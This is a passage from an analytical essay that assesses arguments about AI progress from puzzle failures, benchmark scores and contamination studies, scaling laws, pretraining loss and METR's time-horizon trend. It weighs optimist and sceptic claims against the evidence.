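The two camps also disagreed about tools. Shojaee and colleagues compared a model that runs code with a student who wants to use software in an integration exam, where the teacher already has the answer and wants to know what the student understands. Chan replied that people use AI systems with tools, and that he couldn't write out 1,023 moves without a mistake either, so he would write a script. Both positions are reasonable, but they address different questions, and a result about a model working by hand doesn't apply to the same model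 with a code interpreter.

### Slips or a failure of reasoning?

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also split the Tower of Hanoi into short stretches, so that the model never had to write a long answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro still failed from about eight disks, so the length of the output was not the whole problem. Two copies of the model working together did worse, struggling from four disks and often moving disks back and forth endlessly.

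Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offered a better explanation. They gave three models the exact rule for each Hanoi move, and relabelled the disks at random so that a memorised solution would be useless. Accuracy collapsed with length all the same. They propose that a model's attention, the mechanism by which it picks out the relevant earlier tokens, is slightly off, and that these errors build up until one crosses a threshold and produces a wrong token. From this they derive a formula for accuracy a on a task of length c:

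a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

Here r is a small noise rate, q is roughly the number of wrong directions in which the model can drift, and γ and Γ are the incomplete and ordinary gamma functions. When q is 2, this simplifies to a = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)). Suppose r is 0.0001, a value chosen only for illustration:

| Disks | Moves | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | over 99% |
| 6 | 63 | 92% |
| 7 | 127 | 46% |
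| 8 | 255 | 14% |
| 9 | 511 | 4% |

In the Tower of Hanoi, the model has the same small chance of error on each move at seven disks as at any other number. Its performance appears to drop suddenly because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts, and it fitted most of them well. It failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, possibly because the model switched methods between short and long sums. When they made the model follow one method, the formula fitted. This is decent evidence that accumulating slips are a cause of failure, but all eight tasks were repetitive, and the results don't show that models never fail because they lack a good plan.

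If slips are the trouble, then catching them should help. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the 20-disk puzzle, which has 1,048,575 moves, without a single mistake. They gave each move to a fresh model call that saw only what it needed. They also sampled several answers per move, threw out any that looked malformed, and accepted an answer once it was k votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability p, and there is only one competing wrong answer, then the right answer wins with probability

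pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

With p at 99% and k at 4, the vote picks the wrong move about once in 100 million times, so the whole solution would have no mistakes about 99% of the time. Without voting, a model that accurate would make its first mistake after about 100 moves on average. Small models without special reasoning training were good enough.

People had decided how to cut up the task, however, so this experiment is evidence about carrying out a plan, not about making one.

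The original observation still holds for newer models. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles. Accuracy often fell by more than 50% beyond a certain size, and longer reasoning did not reliably help. They assume that a system following an algorithm would get worse gradually, so they take sudden drops as a sign of pattern matching. Their own arithmetic undermines this, because they estimate the chance of success as p, the chance of getting one move right, multiplied by itself once per move. That gives a sudden drop for anyone who sometimes slips. Somebody who gets 99% of moves right would finish a Tower of Hanoi puzzle with five disks 73% of the time and one with eight disks 8% of the time.

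The Apple paper's two conclusions have therefore held up differently. The researchers had good evidence that the reasoning models of early 2025 couldn't reliably carry out long procedures by hand, and later work has confirmed it. Their inference from this to barriers in general reasoning was weak, because it generalized from four puzzles to reasoning of every kind and treated a failure to execute a method as a failure to understand it. About six weeks after the paper appeared, reasoning systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where the difficulty is finding the argument. That result doesn't strictly refute the researchers, who had only said "may" and gave no date, but it does refute the people who took the paper as proof that the approach was finished.

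Chan says that to be persuaded of a fundamental limit, he would have needed a mathematical proof or a strong empirical trend, an explanation of why the limit matters for the things models already do well, and a reason to think that researchers won't get around it.

### When the optimist's replies are fair

Optimists usually answer an embarrassing failure in one of three ways, and each can be a good reply or an evasion.

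"You used an old model" is a fair reply when the sceptic is talking about what AI can do now, or about a whole kind of system. It's a poor one when the sceptic means a product that people still use, since a company's free chatbot may well be weaker than its best one. It also fails if the newest model makes the same mistake, so the optimist should try the question on that model before replying. Utsho and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was more than a year old by April 2026, but they also tested newer models.

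"People make mistakes too" works against the claim that any mistake proves an inability to reason, because by that standard nobody can reason. Chan's remark about writing a script is the best version of this reply. The reply is much weaker when the sceptic is asking whether to trust the system with a job. That depends on how often it errs compared with the person who would otherwise do the work, and on whether its errors are as easy to spot, since a tired clerk who doesn't know an answer will often say so. The reply also doesn't answer Marcus, who thinks a general intelligence should be able to do long arithmetic reliably, as ordinary computers can. That is a legitimate thing to ask of a machine, but it is a demanding definition of intelligence. Most people can't do long arithmetic reliably either, so a model's failure to do it isn't evidence that it lacks human intelligence.

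"The next version will fix it" is a forecast, and it needs evidence like any other. Later models handled nearly all of the famous failures above within three years, but those failures aren't a fair sample for judging how reliable the forecast is. Companies have every reason to fix mistakes that people laugh at, and people love to retell stories in which a sceptic turned out to be wrong. The reply also doesn't help anyone who has to rely on the present version.

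### Failures that have lasted

GPT-3 made up facts when Hofstadter quizzed it in 2022, and language models still state falsehoods confidently. Sharoff's *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) calls these inventions a natural by-product of how the models work. Developers can reduce them by having a model answer from a fixed set of documents, but the model may still override the documents with what it learned in training. Sharoff argues that holding the model strictly to the documents doesn't solve the problem either, because a useful answer often depends on inferences that the documents don't spell out.

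Models also give wrong answers that sound right. In their puzzle tests, Utsho and colleagues found fluent, confident solutions that broke the rules. Their checking program caught these errors, but people rarely have one for everyday questions, and a bad answer can read just like a good one.

Neither fault shows that these systems can't reason, and the models in the puzzle tests did well on the smaller puzzles. Sceptics have better evidence that the systems still need checking, and that evidence bears more directly on how people should use them.

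### The harm in underclaiming

Bowman argues that understating what AI systems can do hurts people. He accepts that hype is a serious problem, probably worst in company publicity and the media, but he worries about researchers who play down what systems can do in the hope that firms won't deploy harmful ones. A firm that screens job applications with a biased program can see that the program works for the firm's purposes. If researchers have told the firm that such programs understand nothing, it has a reason to ignore them when they correctly say that the program is biased.

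He also argues that people who underestimate today's systems will prepare too late for tomorrow's. Yet change came faster than even he expected. In 2021 he expected language technology to cause upheavals in education, medicine and law "over many years or decades". ChatGPT came out the following year, and within weeks schools were arguing about whether to ban it.

Bowman gives reasons to expect these harms but doesn't measure them. He names no company that dismissed a true warning because of an earlier false one, so the size of the effect is unknown. His argument also doesn't imply that researchers should report fewer failures. He suggests that anyone who describes one should say what kind of model failed, whether it was much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a model like it. He deliberately proposes no matching rule for successes, because developers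 try to preserve successes in the next generation of models and eliminate failures.

Underclaiming can also keep people from benefiting from a tool that works. Sharoff warns of missed opportunities in public consultation, where language models can make official prose easier for more people to follow. He describes a European project that found that at least 92% of the sentences it checked from European Parliament and United Nations documents needed simplifying.

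## Arguments from benchmark scores

A benchmark score counts every answer, so people can't pick only the ones that support their case, as they can when they cite a single demo or blunder. Nguyen argues in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that experiments and benchmark results drive progress in modern AI more than theory does. Much of the debate about the pace of progress is therefore about scores.

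Optimists argue that a model that scores like an expert can do the expert's job, while sceptics argue that the score means nothing because the model trained on the test. Both arguments rest on unstated premises, most of which can be checked.

| Argument | What must be true | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| "It scores like an expert, so it can do the job" | The model worked the answers out | Give it questions it can't have seen |
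| | The comparison is with real experts | Look up who else took the test |
| | The test covers what the job consists of | Have people in the job judge the model's work |
| "It trained on the test, so the score means nothing" | The questions or answers were in the training data | Search the data, if the company allows it |
| | Seeing them is what produced the score | Compare the score with one on unseen questions |

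People usually skip the sceptic's second premise, that the model scored well because it had already seen the test questions. The model may also have the ability being tested, just as a student who has seen last year's exam paper may also know the subject.

### Testing for contamination

Companies seldom publish their training data, so outsiders usually test for contamination indirectly, by comparing a model's score on the public test with its score on equally hard questions that are new to it.

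One way to test for contamination is to write new questions. GSM8K, which OpenAI released in 2021, has about 8,500 grade school arithmetic word problems, and by mid-2024 the top models scored over 95% on it. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write 1,205 new problems in the same style, called GSM1k, without help from AI. Because a harder test would lower scores even without contamination, they matched the number of steps and the size of the answers to GSM8K, then checked the match on people. Shown four old problems and one new one, people picked out the new one 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved slightly more of the new problems than of the old.

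The worst models scored about 8 points lower on the new problems. Microsoft's Phi models and the French company Mistral's models did worse at almost every size, while the strongest GPT, Claude and Gemini models lost little or nothing. Models that assigned a higher probability to the exact text of GSM8K also tended to lose more, as they would if they had partly memorised it. But Phi-2, which lost 6 points, still solved over half of the new problems, and Mistral's largest model showed no sign of contamination. Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for only that model, so Zhang and colleagues lean towards thinking that a strong enough model can solve such problems whether or not it has seen them.

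Another way is to alter the old questions. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and made 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. In a further set, they added a remark that sounds relevant but changes nothing. Somebody picks kiwis for three days, for example, and five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

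| Model | Original 100 | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 11.2 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

"GSM-Symbolic", a paper by researchers mostly at Apple, hypothesised that current language models were "not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and were copying reasoning steps from their training data. People have since cited the paper as proof of this.

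The evidence for the first drop is weaker than it looks. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran the test on 20 of the original 25 models, using statistics that treat the 50 versions of a problem as related. Only eight models showed a significant change. Contrary to the Apple paper's claim, the altered problems also contained larger numbers than the originals, and allowing for this removed the effect in four of the eight. A drop that isn't significant may still be real, because the test used only 100 original questions. They tested only small open models and did not retest the effect of adding irrelevant remarks.

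The irrelevant remarks caused much bigger drops. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a LessWrong post, reran that part of the test with GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Apple hadn't released its remarks, so the post used new ones written by Claude, and scores fell about as far as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then removed every remark that a sensible reader might think mattered. On the 117 of 945 questions that remained, scores fell by 0 to 2 points.

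The paper concluded from this that the 2024 findings no longer describe the best models. But Apple had originally tested the same version of GPT-4o, and its drop vanished too, so the filter explains the change, rather than two years of progress. Either many of the remarks really were ambiguous, or the language model used as a filter removed just the ones that confuse language models. The kiwi question suggests that both are partly true, since few people would subtract the small kiwis.

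*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) provides better evidence about newer models by altering the same 100 problems in seven ways. With irrelevant sentences added, o4-mini got about 97% right and Gemini 2.5 Flash about 95%, almost the same as without them. (These figures give more weight to heavily altered questions.) The weaker GPT-4o mini fell from 89% to 68%. The paper also tested the models on problems with an impossible premise, where the right response is to point this out. All three did so only 7 or 8% of the time and otherwise calculated an answer. The distraction that Apple made famous no longer affects stronger models much, but models from 2025 still had a related fault.

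A third way is to use questions written after the model's training data ended, such as those from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where reasoning systems reached gold-medal standard. Such questions stay fresh only until the next model trains on them, and a new question can still resemble an old one. Earlier studies had found that language models couldn't reliably solve even simple planning problems. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 new planning tasks and used a program to check every plan. GPT-3.5 solved none, the best conventional planning program solved 234, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. When the researchers replaced the meaningful words in the tasks with gibberish, Gemini did worse but still kept up with the best conventional programs, a result that memorised answers can't explain.

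### From a score to a job

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it said that the model had passed a simulated bar exam, the test that American lawyers must pass to practise, with a score around the top 10% of test takers. Eric Martínez, then at MIT, went back over the claim in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* (2024). The figure seemed to come from a February sitting. Many people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July, so they make an easy comparison. Martínez estimated GPT-4's percentile against other groups:

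| Compared with | Whole exam | Essays only |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone sitting in July | 68th | 48th |
| People sitting for the first time | 62nd | 42nd |
| People who passed | 48th | 15th |

He also doubted the essay marks, because the graders hadn't followed the official guidelines. GPT-4 still passed comfortably, and beating about half of newly qualified lawyers on any exam was remarkable in 2023. But only the last row compares it with lawyers, and its score there is average overall and poor on the part that most resembles legal writing.

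Even a perfect exam percentile wouldn't show that a model can do the job. Exams can indicate whether a person can do a job because human skills tend to occur together. Someone who can write a good essay on contract law can nearly always also keep track of appointments, ask a client the obvious question and notice when a case doesn't exist, so examiners don't need to test those things. Nobody has shown that models' skills occur together in the same way, and a model that writes a good essay may cite a case it invented.

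In software, the gap between benchmark scores and real work can be measured. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real issues, mostly bug reports, from 12 open-source projects. According to the research group Epoch AI, the model gets the issue and the code as it was before the fix, and writes a patch. The patch succeeds if the tests that failed because of the bug now pass and the other tests still pass. By 2025 the best agents solved well over half of the issues, but this doesn't show that they could do over half of a maintainer's repairs.

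For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 AI patches, most of which had passed the tests. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change, and to merge it is to accept it.) The reviewers didn't know who or what had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged and accepted only 68% of them, which shows how much these judgments depend on taste. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so that a model with 34% counts as 50%. After that adjustment, the models' scores were still 24 points below their automatic test scores, and about half of the patches that passed the tests were not good enough to merge. Some had poor style, some broke other code and some didn't fix the bug.

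The models had only one try, without the feedback a human contributor would get, so METR doesn't claim that they lack the ability. The newest model in the study came out in September 2025, two months before the ones Willison credits with making coding agents useful every day. METR says the gap makes it slightly less surprising that AI tools slowed experienced developers down in one of its earlier studies.

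OpenAI has since given up on the test, citing contamination and faulty design, although Epoch AI had put the share of flawed tasks at only 5 to 10%. OpenAI recommended a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro, and the best score on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited SWE-Bench Pro too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Some of these tasks reject correct solutions, some accept incomplete ones, and some check for things that the instructions don't mention.

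If 30% of the tasks are broken and the best model fails only 20%, then it passed at least a third of the broken ones. Loose tests explain some of these passes, but OpenAI's reviewers found loose tests in less than a tenth of the benchmark. The model probably also met a few requirements that the tasks didn't state. It could have guessed them from the surrounding code, or its training data could have included the real fix.

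### Humanity's Last Exam

When models solve a test, researchers write a harder one. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) remarks that each new test can cost more because fewer people are expert enough to write it. Humanity's Last Exam was an attempt to write the last of these tests. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected about 2,500 questions from nearly a thousand specialists, in subjects from ancient languages to algebra. Each question has a short answer that a grader can check. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025) reported that the best model scored 8% on the full set. In November 2026, Anthropic announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% with tools.

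Part of this rise comes from how the organisers chose the questions. They tried each proposed question on the leading models of 2024 and kept the ones those models got wrong. Suppose a model can answer half of the hard questions that specialists write. The filter removes that half, and the model scores about zero on the rest. A later model that is no better overall, but gets different questions wrong, would score well above zero. So the 8% score understated how well the models of early 2025 could answer hard specialist questions.

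The scores also aren't directly comparable, because the 8% was for a model without tools, while Fable 5.2 could use them. The questions have been public since early 2025, so a later model may have been trained on them, and one with web access may find answers online. Some of the official answers are wrong, too. The research organisation FutureHouse estimated in 2025 that about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers conflicted with published work.

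These complaints account for only part of the rise, and the models did get much better at answering difficult questions with short, definite answers. The organisers have since issued a cleaned-up version with 1,000 questions, HLE-Diamond, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported in October 2026 that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it. AI systems have also proved theorems that had no known proof, so they couldn't have looked the proofs up.

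A high score on Humanity's Last Exam shows less than the test's name suggests. When Phan and colleagues introduced the test, they wrote that a high score would show expert-level performance on closed questions, but would not by itself show that a model could do research on its own. Somebody has already chosen, worded and answered each exam question, while much of a researcher's work is choosing the question.

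### Why points are not units of ability

A rise of 66 points on a benchmark is not necessarily three times the progress of a rise of 22, because the difficulty of the items may be unevenly spaced. For example, a high-jump contest might have ten bars, with eight a centimetre apart from 1.50 to 1.57 metres and the other two at 1.70 and 2.00. If the score is the share of bars cleared, an athlete who improves from 1.49 to 1.57 goes from 0% to 80%. The next 13 centimetres add 10 points, and the 30 after that add another 10. Judging by her score, her progress appears to have almost stopped, although her largest gains in height came last.

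The height of a high-jump bar can be checked with a tape measure, but there is no equivalent for ability at law or programming, so nobody knows how much more ability a harder test requires than an easier one. Nguyen observes that "intelligence" doesn't work in AI as mass or charge does in physics, because its meaning depends on context and changes as new systems appear.

Statisticians who study exams have a partial remedy. They assume that the chance of a right answer depends on the gap between the test taker's ability a and the question's difficulty d:

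chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d))

On this curve, the steps from 50% to 73%, from 73% to 88% and from 88% to 95% are all the same size. If a test's questions are all about equally hard, the rise on Humanity's Last Exam from 8% to 74% would be about as big as a rise from 74% to 99%, though it is more than twice as big in percentage points. But the curve is an assumption, and other curves that fit the scores about as well give different sizes. METR instead measures the length of the tasks a model can do, which gives a real unit, though one of time rather than ability.

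Despite these problems, a model that beats another by a clear margin on a fair test is probably better at that kind of question. But the scores don't show how fast ability is improving. A sceptic who sees scores creep from 90% to 93% and says that progress is stalling, and an optimist who sees SWE-Bench Pro scores more than triple in eight months and says that coding ability has tripled, are both wrongly assuming that ability rises in proportion to scores.

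### Which arguments held up

Optimists' inference from expert scores to expert work was weak in both law and software. In software the conclusion was premature. Agents that passed the tests in mid-2025 still produced patches that maintainers would have sent back, but agents became useful for everyday work some months later. In law, the 2023 percentile was wrong as a comparison with lawyers, and the larger claim about legal work usually came without a date, so it is untested. Optimists did better with the modest argument that rising scores on a test mean models are improving at that kind of task. In METR's study, maintainers also accepted more patches from later models, though acceptance may have risen more slowly than test scores.

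Sceptics were right that contamination inflates benchmark scores, and Zhang and colleagues measured the inflation in one case. But inflated scores can still be meaningful, as Phi-2's were, and later results on fresh questions show that the strongest models' scores are too. Apple's conclusion about genuine reasoning was also weakly supported, because the drops in score behind it were small for the best models or depended partly on how one reads a remark about kiwis.

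The sceptics' best argument is that a test covers only part of a job. This argument doesn't depend on contamination, and the maintainers' reviews support it for the models of 2024 and 2025. An optimist who wants to rebut it for a newer model can repeat METR's experiment, which used four reviewers and a few hundred patches.

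## Arguments from trend lines

Benchmark scores usually rise when plotted against the models' release dates, and people disagree about where they will go next. Optimists argue that the line on the graph is straight and so should be extended, while sceptics say that every curve flattens and this one is flattening now.

Extending a trend line assumes that the causes of past growth will continue. In AI those causes are money, chips, data and new ideas, and any of them could run short. Sceptics are right that nothing grows forever, but we can't work out from that alone when this trend will stop. Doctors can say roughly when a child will stop growing because they have seen millions of others stop. Nobody has seen other technologies like AI run their course, so sceptics need separate evidence that the trend is ending now.

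In a discussion on Astral Codex Ten, one participant defended extrapolation by pointing to Moore's law (the decades-long doubling of the number of transistors on a chip), American economic output and the spread of solar panels. Another said that people who predict the end of a trend have a worse record than people who predict that it will continue. That may be right, but neither counted cases, and the examples are a biased sample because trends that bend after a few years don't become famous. The first participant also suggested giving equal odds to progress slower than the trend, on it and faster than it, which yields a two-thirds chance of human-level AI within five to ten years, but the equal odds are a guess and don't come from the trend data.

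### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula for how a model's errors shrink as its makers spend more on training it. The usual measure of error is pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns some probability to "chocolate". The loss is the average, over every token in a text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to that token. Lower is better. A loss of 0.99 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 37%, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%.

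In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, found that loss falls as a power law in computing power, data and the number of adjustable values in the model. CoRecursive, a programming podcast, reproduces their graphs. For computing power the formula is

L = a · C⁻ᵇ

where L is the loss, C is the computing power used in training, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from smaller models. If both axes of the graph are logarithmic, the formula gives a straight line. Kaplan's team put b at about 0.05. At that value, ten times as much computing power cuts the loss by only 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much.

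Optimists and sceptics can both cite this law, because the line is straight but each step along it costs ten times as much as the one before. For years the industry raised its spending fast enough to keep moving along the line.

The law also doesn't predict what a model will be able to do once its loss reaches a given value, which is what people most want to know. Yudkowsky said in November 2026 that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear where on the scale, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

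### Why early data can't show the bend

Suppose one quantity starts at 1 and grows exponentially, by the same percentage every month. Another starts at 1 and at first grows about as fast, but slows as it nears a ceiling, tracing an S-curve. When the exponential has reached E, the standard S-curve with a ceiling of 100 has reached 100E / (99 + E).

| Exponential | S-curve, ceiling 100 | S-curve, ceiling 1,000 |
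|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 50 | 91 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 500 |

When the exponential reaches 10, the lower S-curve is only 8% below it, a gap smaller than the noise in most measurements of AI. When the exponential reaches 100, the S-curve is at about 50, halfway to its ceiling. Someone who has only the early points can't tell whether the ceiling is 100 or 1,000, or whether there is one at all.

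A trend line that has been straight so far is no evidence that a ceiling on progress is far away, and a couple of disappointing points are little evidence that it is close, because noise also produces them. If the trend line measures what AI can do by any method, a new method can start its own S-curve as an old one levels off, so that the total keeps climbing.

### The announced walls of 2022, 2024 and 2025

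In "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" (*Nautilus*, March 2022), Marcus argued that scaling laws were only observations that might stop holding, and that they didn't measure genuine comprehension. He also suggested, more cautiously than his title, that deep learning might already be approaching diminishing returns. DALL-E 2 followed within weeks and GPT-4 a year later. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI now gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, a large drop by the company's later standards.

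In "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", Marcus was right that a scaling law is a regularity and not a law of nature, and that scale alone wouldn't stop models from stating falsehoods. But his evidence that a wall was near was weak, since it was mostly things that models did badly at the time, and later events refuted the title.

The late 2024 reports that scaling was slowing had better sources than earlier ones. In November *The Information* reported that OpenAI's next big model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Reuters quoted Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had championed scaling, as saying that the gains from bigger pretraining had levelled off. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted "there is no wall". Orion came out in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, and many users found it only a little better than the models they already had.

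By then OpenAI had another way to improve its models. It had released o1, its first reasoning model, two months before the reports, and o3 followed in April 2025. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares o3 with GPT-4o. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but o3 had a capability score of 149 and GPT-4o had 127. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

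Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. It also finds that METR's time horizon began to grow 40% faster that October, a month before newspapers reported that AI progress was hitting a wall.

GPT-5 came out in August 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) called it "a significant leap in intelligence over all our previous models". Marcus called it overdue, overhyped and underwhelming, and *The New Yorker* asked what would happen if AI didn't get much better than this. Anyone who concluded from the launch that AI wouldn't get much better was assuming that version numbers mark equal steps, so that the move from 4 to 5 should feel as big as the move from 3 to 4. Epoch AI's index puts GPT-5 at 150. If Lorica's figures come from the same index, as they seem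 to, GPT-5 was only one point above the four-month-old o3, so most of the gain over GPT-4 had already come with o3.

People disappointed by GPT-5's launch had reason to be, but they were wrong about the trend. Coding agents became useful for daily work three months later, and by February 2026 METR's longest time-horizon estimate for any model was five times its estimate for GPT-5.

### Less from pretraining, or no more progress

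People who say AI has hit a wall may mean that scaling up pretraining now brings smaller gains, or that progress will stop. Sutskever meant only the first, and he expected researchers to find something else to scale. Many readers took the reports to mean that progress was ending.

For two years nobody outside the companies could check the claim about pretraining. In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. OpenAI's chief scientist argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026) that this loss is the key to understanding progress in AI, because other techniques mostly harness what pretraining has produced.

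Zvi Mowshowitz points out on his blog, Don't Worry About the Vase, that the loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years later. The exception was GPT-4.5, which was much bigger and scored about as well as GPT-5.5 did in 2026. So the insiders of 2024 had a point. Making a model bigger still lowered the loss, but not by enough to justify the cost, and OpenAI went back to smaller models. Nearly all of its progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from work done after pretraining.

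Pretraining loss then began to fall much faster. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight segments to OpenAI's data for METR and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Raschka took the data as proof that pretraining had never plateaued. That is true of what pretraining can do, but less true of the gains OpenAI's main models got from it for most of three years.

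The kink may not be real. OpenAI's sample of code is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may affect the comparison. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, accepts the kink but attributes it to OpenAI fixing a two-year failure to scale up pretraining and then applying two years of accumulated research at once. If that is right, the steep part of the line reflects OpenAI catching up, and extending it would be a mistake.

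Forecasts from trend lines depend heavily on the choice of slope. OpenAI says a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics, and that further transformative abilities should arrive at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about five months at the 2026 rate and almost three years at the earlier, slower rate. It is too early to tell whether OpenAI's forecast is right.

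Researchers can also estimate how much progress would continue if pretraining stopped improving. Kaplan (2026), now Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* studied 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same pretraining loss, later ones scored higher on Epoch AI's index, by 6.9 points per year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of the progress (between 35% and 75%) didn't need better pretraining. Ivanov warns that the result may not apply to the leading companies, but OpenAI's record from 2023 to 2025 suggests the same.

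It was therefore sound to infer that larger pretraining runs would bring smaller gains, and OpenAI's own figures supported this until early 2026. But it didn't follow that progress would stop, and later events have refuted that claim.

### METR's time horizon

Optimists extend METR's time horizon more often than any other line in AI. To find the task length at which a model has even odds, METR fits a curve for the chance of success p against the time t that a task takes a person:

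p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here h is the model's 50% horizon and k sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If k is 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon succeeds at 80% of three-hour tasks and 10% of 108-hour tasks. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the researchers behind the measure, uses the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which has a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes.

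METR's original paper, from March 2025, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It added that the pace might have risen in 2024, with a doubling every three to five months, but only six models supported that. *METR Time Horizons* describes a later update, in which the newest models doubled the horizon about every three and a half months. Over a year, the slower rate multiplies the horizon by 3.3 and the faster one by about 10. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. From there, reaching a working month of 160 hours would take 26 months at the slower rate and 13 at the faster one.

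Someone who takes this trend line seriously can still underestimate progress. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra guessed that the time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, while the long-run trend pointed to just under 20. In March, after Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, she abandoned that forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). She now expected more than 100 hours by December, if anyone could measure it.

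With its old tasks, METR probably can't measure time horizons precisely enough to tell whether progress is following the fast trend or the slow one. Its 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which covers about a year of progress at the fast rate or two years at the slow one. The set had only 19 tasks that would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of those at least once and four reliably. For many of the long tasks, METR estimated how long a person would need instead of timing anyone.

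Cotra also doubts that time horizons mean much beyond a few weeks. A six-month software project, unlike a one-hour debugging job, consists largely of smaller jobs that can usefully be split among people. If agents can reliably do 80-hour tasks and pass work to one another, they might keep making progress on projects of almost any size. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because somebody has to understand the whole project well enough to divide it up.

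In November 2026 METR replaced its old task set with one that includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Some trend lines are still exponential, but models did worse on tasks that call for judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

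### Criticisms of the line

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) treats the human completion times as uncertain, which METR's analysis doesn't. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were less stable. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and a consistent error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The slope of the trend line is therefore more trustworthy than any point on it, unless METR used stronger people to time the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler had no data to check.

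Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. METR's method assumes instead that each doubling in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. A model's horizon can therefore rise tenfold, from 3 minutes to 30, with little real improvement, while another tenfold rise, to 5 hours, takes much more. Some of the trend line's steepness while models were crossing that range came from the way METR measures difficulty.

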